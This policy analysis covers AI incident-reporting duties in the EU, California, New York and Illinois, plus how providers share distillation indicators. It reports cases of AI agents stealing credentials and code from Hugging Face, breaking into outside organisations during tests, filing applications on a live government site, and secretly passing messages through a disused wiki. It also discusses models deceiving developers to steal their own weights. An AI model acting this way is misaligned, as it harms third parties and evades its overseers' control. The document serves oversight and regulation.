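On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template based on these items (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Providers should state this at the top of the report, along with the date of any earlier report it updates.

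Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date they wrote it or the date of the incident, whichever is later. This rule covers information that providers gather for incident reporting and probably does not require them to keep every raw log that long, so prompts may be gone before anyone discovers an incident. A recital to the code warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident, and gives this as a reason to set up record-keeping in advance.

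### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but legal writers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

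The harm was probably serious enough. The agents took credentials and private source code from a real company, and cyberattacks are one of the code's two examples of a serious cybersecurity breach.

It is less clear whether the rules covered the models. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) distinguishes from the unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off Sol's safety classifiers for the test, but the code treats versions with different safeguards as the same model. If Sol was on the market in July, the attack involved a model that Article 55 covered.

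On that reading, Bastians and Herbosch are right on both points. The attack was reportable because OpenAI was testing a released model alongside an unreleased one. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Küsters' objection would be much stronger. Signatories of the voluntary code have promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, but the code cannot create a legal duty that the Act excludes.

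This gap affects theft too. An unreleased model may be the one a thief wants most, and a provider could argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to it.

A second OpenAI case shows how an incident can fall outside the rules because it did no measurable harm. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI reported this to the Commission as well. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the case into any of the Act's categories of harm. He suggests that companies may report doubtful cases because the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is less confident that this principle will hold in practice.

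### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
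- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage to property, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

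New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Under all three laws, a developer therefore does not have to report that a person stole or altered its model weights unless someone has died or been injured as a result.

A model that steals its own weights might be reportable sooner. If it deceived its developer to do so, the fourth category could apply without any injury. The theft could also meet the billion-dollar threshold, because California's definition of property includes intangible property and a leading model's weights might be worth that much. But the developer would still have a copy, so it would have to decide whether it had lost the property. A fall in the company's share price would not count toward the threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

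California also requires developers to report emergencies within 24 hours, but this rule may not help after a theft. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the rule would not require a developer to report a thief's threat to use the stolen model in an attack the next day, although any sensible developer would call the police anyway.

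New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). New York's penalties are up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, while California's limit is 1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad powers to write more detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the duties there may grow.

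California asks for much less information than the EU. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which should make companies more willing to report frankly.

### Federal, securities and data-protection duties

In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on responding to incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies still decide how, when and what to report when AI systems break out of their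 controls.

Some general laws would apply to a theft that the state AI laws do not cover. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a company's best model would very probably be material. This rule already covers Google and Microsoft, and would cover Anthropic once it completes its planned stock market listing.

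NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires cloud companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A 2024 EU regulation counts the exfiltration of a cloud company's trade secrets as a significant incident, and unreleased weights are a good example of such secrets. It is less clear whether selling access to a model makes a provider a cloud company.

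The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This deadline would apply if the thief also took customers' conversations. Theft of the weights alone might also count as a breach of personal data if someone could extract personal data from them, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

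### One theft under every regime

Suppose a Californian provider sells a frontier model in the EU, New York and Illinois, and its shares trade on an American exchange. An intruder copies the model's weights in March 2027, when New York's law is in force.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An intruder copies all the weights with an engineer's stolen login | Nothing, because nobody knows |
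| 15 March | Staff notice a large unexplained transfer from a testing machine | Preserve the logs |
| 17 March, 09:00 | The storage log shows that the stolen login opened every weight file | The EU code's five days start |
| 18 March, 09:00 | Investigators look for other stolen logins | Send the NIS2 early warning, if it counts as a cloud company |
| 19 March | Executives decide that the theft is material | The four business days for investors start |
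| 20 March, 09:00 | Investigators check whether customer data left too | Send the full NIS2 notification, and a GDPR notification if personal data left |
| 22 March | The provider files its first report with the AI Office | This is the last day under the code |
| 25 March | The provider publishes a notice to investors | This is the last day under the securities rule |
| 19 April | The investigation continues | Send the first four-weekly update; the next is due on 17 May |
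| 1 June | The provider has rebuilt its systems and reassessed the risks | The 60 days for the final report start |
| 31 July | The provider files the final report | This is the last day; keep the documents until at least July 2032 |
| 10 September | Police report that a criminal used the stolen model to plan a poisoning that seriously injured two people | The three state laws now apply |
| 13 September | The provider reports to New York | The 72 hours end |
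| 25 September | The provider reports to California and again to the AI Office | California's 15 days end, as does the code's limit for serious harm to health |

The states had no right to a report for more than six months after the theft. During that time, the provider could have told the AI Office, European cybersecurity authorities and its shareholders about the theft without telling the state where it is headquartered.

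The EU reporting period might also have started on 15 March. If that day's transfer was large enough to suggest that it included model weights, a regulator could argue that the provider already had a reasonable suspicion. The first report would then have been due on 20 March, and the provider would have filed it two days late. The incident record should therefore state when staff first suspected that weights were involved and what evidence they had then.

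### A distillation campaign under the same rules

Suppose instead that linked accounts collect 20 million answers from the same model between 1 March and 12 April, and staff connect them to a rival on 20 April. The provider probably does not have to report this to any AI regulator.

The state laws do not apply, because nobody gained access to the weights and nobody was hurt. The EU code's definition of exfiltration does not fit either, because it covers assets taken from secure storage, and here the provider itself sent the answers. The code's list of serious cybersecurity breaches is open-ended, so a regulator could try to include a campaign that used thousands of fraudulent accounts. But the incident would still have to meet the Act's definition, and the provider would struggle to show serious harm to its property because it cannot tell how much the rival's model improved.

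General laws would apply only in some cases. A listed provider would have to tell investors if the campaign was a material cybersecurity incident. The GDPR could apply if the operators used stolen customer accounts and could read saved conversations. Under NIS2, the provider would have to decide whether the answers were trade secrets, and the law on that is unsettled.

The companies' disclosures of distillation in 2026 were therefore probably voluntary. Each company could choose which campaigns to describe and when, so the published cases are a poor guide to how common distillation is.

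### Deadlines that start at awareness

Nearly all these deadlines start when the provider discovers the incident or reaches a conclusion about it, so a provider with poor monitoring can report a theft months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The 2026 cases show how long discovery can take.

Anthropic found on 24 July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and disclosed this publicly on 30 July. If the EU code's five-day limit applied, it ran from the date of discovery and expired on 29 July. The earliest breach was in April, about three months before Anthropic discovered it.

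*When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that OpenAI said it learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the attack to its own systems on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have ended on 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in late June would not have started the five-day period, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

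In the German wiki case, outside researchers found the agents' posts before OpenAI or the AI Office detected them through monitoring. TNW reports that OpenAI's leaders then knew about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission will not disclose when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company filed it without undue delay.

Providers can also be slow to report an incident after they learn of it. The Medicare portal, a US government health insurance site, was accessed on 18 June. The provider involved learned of the access in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after learning of it. Another case took longer to become public. According to Hoefer, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department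 website in May and August.

New York's wording allows even more delay, because a company can know about a theft for weeks before it "determines" that the theft caused an injury. It also gives companies a reason to investigate slowly. The EU code avoids part of this problem because a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger reporting.

The required contents of a report make late discovery hard to notice. The code's nine items include the start and end of the incident, but not when the first alert occurred or when the provider became aware of the incident. The only date California requires is that of the incident. An authority that receives a report on 22 March about a theft on 1 March cannot tell from this information whether the provider met the deadline. A provider that wants to show it acted properly should add the times of the first alert, the first suspicion, the confirmation and the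 report.

A provider cannot report a theft it does not know about, so a deadline counted from the theft would not work. Regulators could instead set minimum standards for detection and ask how long detection took, which is one of the questions Arnold and Llerena say reports should answer. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. This would at least let investigators work out afterwards when a provider could have noticed the theft.

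People who work with providers of general-purpose models can also report violations to the AI Office anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer who knows of an unreported theft could use this channel, but not the AI Office's ordinary complaints tool, which excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55.

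### Whether to report near misses

Signatories to the EU code have to consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether their safety framework needs reassessment, but they do not have to report every one. The AI Act never mentions near misses. Hennis counts three places where the code does, and item 9 of the contents of an incident report, which covers data on near misses, is a fourth.

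GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. It points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents attacked. California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack was below the state's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena add that a law limited to deaths and enormous losses gives a government little information it would not get anyway. They argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they do no harm. Their argument is convincing for theft, because warnings to others are most useful before the thief has used the model.

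The main practical objection to reporting near misses is volume. The code's definition of a near miss covers any situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which is loose enough to include many blocked jailbreaks. If every blocked jailbreak counted, a provider whose safeguards stopped 2,900 attempts a day would file more than a million reports a year. State agencies with small staffs could not read that many, and the provider's incident team would have less time to contain real attacks.

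Reporting near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them, since those that look hardest would have the most to report. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. Such protection could benefit a careless company, so it should depend on whether the company repairs the fault. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, and send a brief notice first and the details after the event.

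A report that describes how an intruder almost reached the weights could also help another intruder, particularly if the fault still exists. An authority can reduce this risk by accepting a brief notice and letting the provider keep the technical details on its own systems until the fault is fixed.

Regulators could require individual reports only for near misses that would have been critical if they had gone slightly differently. A folder of a leading model's weights left open to the internet would qualify, even if no outsider had read it. For blocked jailbreaks and failed logins, a quarterly count by category would be enough if the company also stated how it counted them and whether its detection methods had changed.

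## Sharing indicators with other developers, cloud platforms and governments

A provider can search only its own records. If an operator spreads a campaign over several companies, each sees a small part of it, and the pattern may appear only when they compare logs. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies divide their campaigns this way to avoid detection at any single point.

### A campaign divided among four companies

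Suppose an operator wants worked answers to a public collection of programming problems. It opens 30 accounts at each of three providers, using the same 30 payment cards, and buys more access from a reseller.

| Company | What its records show | How its staff would probably explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Providers A, B and C, each | 30 accounts with 30 different cards, each sending 40 problems a day | Unconnected programmers |
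| Reseller | One business customer sending 1,200 problems a day to models from all three providers | A company comparing models |

The providers cannot pick out this customer in the reseller's mixed traffic.

When the four companies combine their records, they find 4,800 requests a day that follow one template. Every card pays for an account at each of the three providers. The operator never sends the same problem twice, whereas a company comparing models would send each problem to all of them. One afternoon provider A closes ten of the accounts, which together had sent 400 requests a day. The reseller's customer then goes from 1,200 requests a day to 1,600.

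The shared cards alone could have an innocent explanation. The divided collection and the move to the reseller are much harder to explain innocently, and no single company could have noticed either. But the comparison requires the reseller's help, and a reseller that earns money by hiding its customers' details has little reason to cooperate.

### The channels and their record

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. In April 2026, reports first appeared that members were using the Forum to share information about distillation. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

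The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later described a much more limited effort. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), he testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Neither account gives the number of indicators members exchanged or the number of campaigns they found as a result. Amazon and Meta are also members, so the Forum includes the three largest cloud companies, but it has no start-ups or smaller companies. SpaceXAI is not a member, and the reseller in the example would not be either.

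MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue, also runs a scheme in which companies submit AI incidents and trusted participants receive anonymised accounts of them. A security team can learn about a new technique from these accounts, but they are less useful for stopping a live campaign, because anonymising them removes the addresses and cards that another company would search for. The agencies' use of ATLAS in their September advisory is not evidence that companies use the incident scheme.

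Companies can also report to government. CISA (2025) published a playbook that explains how to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency, and how the agency uses it. A newer clearinghouse at the US Treasury, GOLD EAGLE, brings companies and agencies together to find and repair software flaws, so it would suit reports of a weakness in a system that stores model weights better than reports of a network of fraudulent accounts.

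The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Other industries have such centres, which collect and distribute warnings from members. The plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior CISA official said that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

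### The White House memorandum of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. The table compares the memorandum's four commitments, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, with later events.

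| Commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| Share information with American AI companies about the tactics and the actors | The September advisory named six companies and described their methods |
| Help companies to coordinate their defences | By early August the competition authorities had issued no guidance on what rivals may share about AI security |
| Develop best practices with industry | The advisory recommended better detection, altered responses and sharing between companies |
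| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing |

The first commitment is hard to judge, because a public advisory does not show how much confidential intelligence the companies receive. Kratsios also said in July that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. This accusation would be more useful to other providers if they had the account details behind it. A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

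Uren thought the commitments reasonable but compared them with the ineffective measures the US had used for 20 years against Chinese intellectual property theft. He was disappointed that the memorandum did not mention restrictions on chip exports. Toner favours sharing threat intelligence partly because it also helps against break-ins and disloyal employees, so it could be worthwhile even if it does little to stop distillation.

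The day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would set up a confidential channel for companies to report extraction to the government. It would also require a public list of the attackers and permit sanctions against them.

### What to share

The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, suggests that companies share account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. These differ in how much they help the recipient and in what they reveal about customers.

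| Information | What the recipient can do with it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Search its logs within minutes | They soon go out of date, and a proxy's address may also serve honest customers |
| Email domains | Find accounts that someone registered in bulk | A public email service would match millions of people, and new domains are cheap |
| Payment fingerprints | Link accounts at different companies | They can identify a person, who may be the victim of a stolen card |
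| Timing patterns | Recognise traffic that moves after another company blocks it | They reveal little about individuals but are weak evidence alone and need accurate clocks |
| Prompts | See what the operator wants and search for the same template | They may contain confidential text, or a jailbreak that a reader could reuse |

A provider can reduce these drawbacks by sharing the least revealing information first. In the example, provider A could send the others the time it closed the ten accounts and a version of the template with the problems removed. If provider B found similar traffic, the two could then compare cards. Sending all the prompts at the start would expose many more customers if the suspicion were wrong.

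### Handling markings

A handling marking tells recipients how far they may pass information on. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
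| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

One case may need several markings. Provider A could mark the payment fingerprints AMBER+STRICT, so that provider B's fraud team can use them but cannot forward them to a cloud customer. It could mark the description of the template GREEN. The September advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, so the companies accused in it can also read it and change their methods.

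A marking does not encrypt data, and a recipient can ignore it. Companies that exchange customer data therefore need a contract that sets out who may open the data, when they must delete it and what happens after a leak.

### Matching customers without revealing them

Two companies can look for payment cards that appear in both their records by exchanging hashes instead of card numbers, but ordinary hashes give poor protection because someone can hash possible values until one matches. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in less than five seconds. If someone knows the first six digits of a 16-digit card number, which identify the bank, only about a billion valid numbers remain to try.

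Hashing entries with a secret key stops outsiders from guessing them. But two companies' hashes will match only if both use the same key, which lets each company guess the other's entries.

Private set intersection avoids the shared key. The two providers agree on a large prime number *p* and on a way of turning each card number into a number *h*. Provider A chooses a secret number *a*, and provider B a secret number *b*. A sends B *h*ᵃ mod *p* for each of its cards, and B raises each result to the power *b*. B sends A *h*ᵇ mod *p* for each of its own cards, and A raises each result to the power *a*. If both started with the same card, both end with *h*ᵃᵇ mod *p*.

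In a small example, *p* = 23, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and a card has *h* = 4. Provider A sends 4³ mod 23, which is 18, and B turns this into 18⁵ mod 23, which is 3. Provider B sends 4⁵ mod 23, which is 12, and A turns this into 12³ mod 23, which is also 3. A different card with *h* = 9 would give 6, so it would not match. Real systems use far larger numbers so that neither company can work out the other's secret. If B returns A's numbers in their original order, A learns which of its cards B also has and how many other cards B has, but nothing else about those other cards.

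The method has several limits:

- A dishonest company could enter millions of guessed card numbers to find out who a rival's customers are. The agreement should therefore limit the size of each list, and an auditor should check where the entries came from.
- It finds only exact matches. An operator who uses a new card at each provider will escape it, and two variations of a prompt will not match.
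- A match shows that two companies have a card in common, which is also true of everyone who subscribes to both services. Each company should enter only accounts that it already suspects for other reasons.

### Competition law

Competition authorities are wary of rivals exchanging information about customers, because this can help them fix prices or jointly refuse to serve someone. Just Security argues that narrow information sharing about distillation would probably be lawful, but that company lawyers have to analyse each case and tend to be cautious. Lawfare adds that even believing the authorities might act can deter companies from sharing.

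The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, without a replacement. They have since asked the public for comments on new ones, according to CEI, an American free-market research group. More encouragingly, the agencies said in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A similar statement on AI would help, but it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

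Two senators and two representatives introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July 2026. The bill would give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they shared information in good faith and exclusively to reduce listed AI security risks. Companies would have to prove that they met these conditions, and recipients would need internal controls against other uses of the information. The bill would not protect boycotts or exchanges of price information.

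Its definition of unauthorised access explicitly includes systematic querying to distil a model. But the listed distillation risk covers distillation by China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and by organisations they control. A provider that has just found a suspicious group of accounts usually does not know who runs them, so it would have to argue that one of these countries might be responsible, or that the case involves another listed risk, such as help with a weapon.

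Just Security's August article supports the bill, and its authors disclose that their organisation advised the bill's sponsors on it. They consider antitrust a central obstacle but accept that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Changing the law would not remove either.

### Privacy, liability and the 2015 Act

The main US protection for sharing cyber information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. It protects companies from antitrust liability when they share cyber threat information with each other, and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Sharing information with the government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, and the information is exempt from freedom of information requests. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes,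 according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

These protections address much of the fear of liability, but only if the Act applies. It would probably cover indicators from a stolen key or a break-in where model weights are stored, because these are ordinary cyberattacks. It is much less certain to cover indicators from accounts that pay for a model's answers under false names, and Just Security says that the Act does not cover current AI risks. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. A company with European customers must also comply with the GDPR, under which a hashed card number will often still count as personal data because someone can link it back to its owner.

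The Act has also become unreliable, because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods.

| Date | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ends |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another brief lapse, a new law extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap budget extends it to 11 December 2026 |

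The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that kept sharing during the gaps therefore regained its protection, but could not have counted on that at the time. The Republican senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

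The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. In early November the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Until Congress decides, a provider should have its lawyers check before each exchange that the Act is in force, and decide in advance what staff may still share if it lapses.

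Group discussions carry a separate liability risk. The Department of Homeland Security has a new council for discussing threats with critical infrastructure operators, but its charter omits the liability protection that the previous council offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

### When several providers exclude the same customer

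If one provider blocks a customer by mistake, the customer can still use another provider. But if providers share lists of suspects and act on them automatically, one mistake can shut the customer out of every leading model on the same day. Suppose a university pays for 50 researchers' accounts with one card, and the researchers all send similar prompts to test how models reason. Provider A flags the card and shares its details with providers B and C, which close the university's accounts without checking their own logs.

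Provider A may then take the other closures as confirmation, although all three decisions rest on its original flag. To prevent this, companies should record in every shared entry which company observed the activity, what it saw and how confident it is. They should also mark anything they learned from someone else as second-hand.

Each recipient should also find evidence in its own records before it acts, and make its own decision. This protects customers and looks less like a boycott, which even the proposed law would not excuse. However, an operator can keep collecting answers while staff check. A temporary usage limit would reduce how many it collects in that time.

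If the university proves its innocence to provider A, the provider must also send a correction to everyone who received the flag. To do this, it needs a log of what it shared, with whom, when, under which marking and on what legal basis. The log also lets it tell the university who received the accusation. Recipients should confirm that they have removed the entry and reviewed any action they took because of it.
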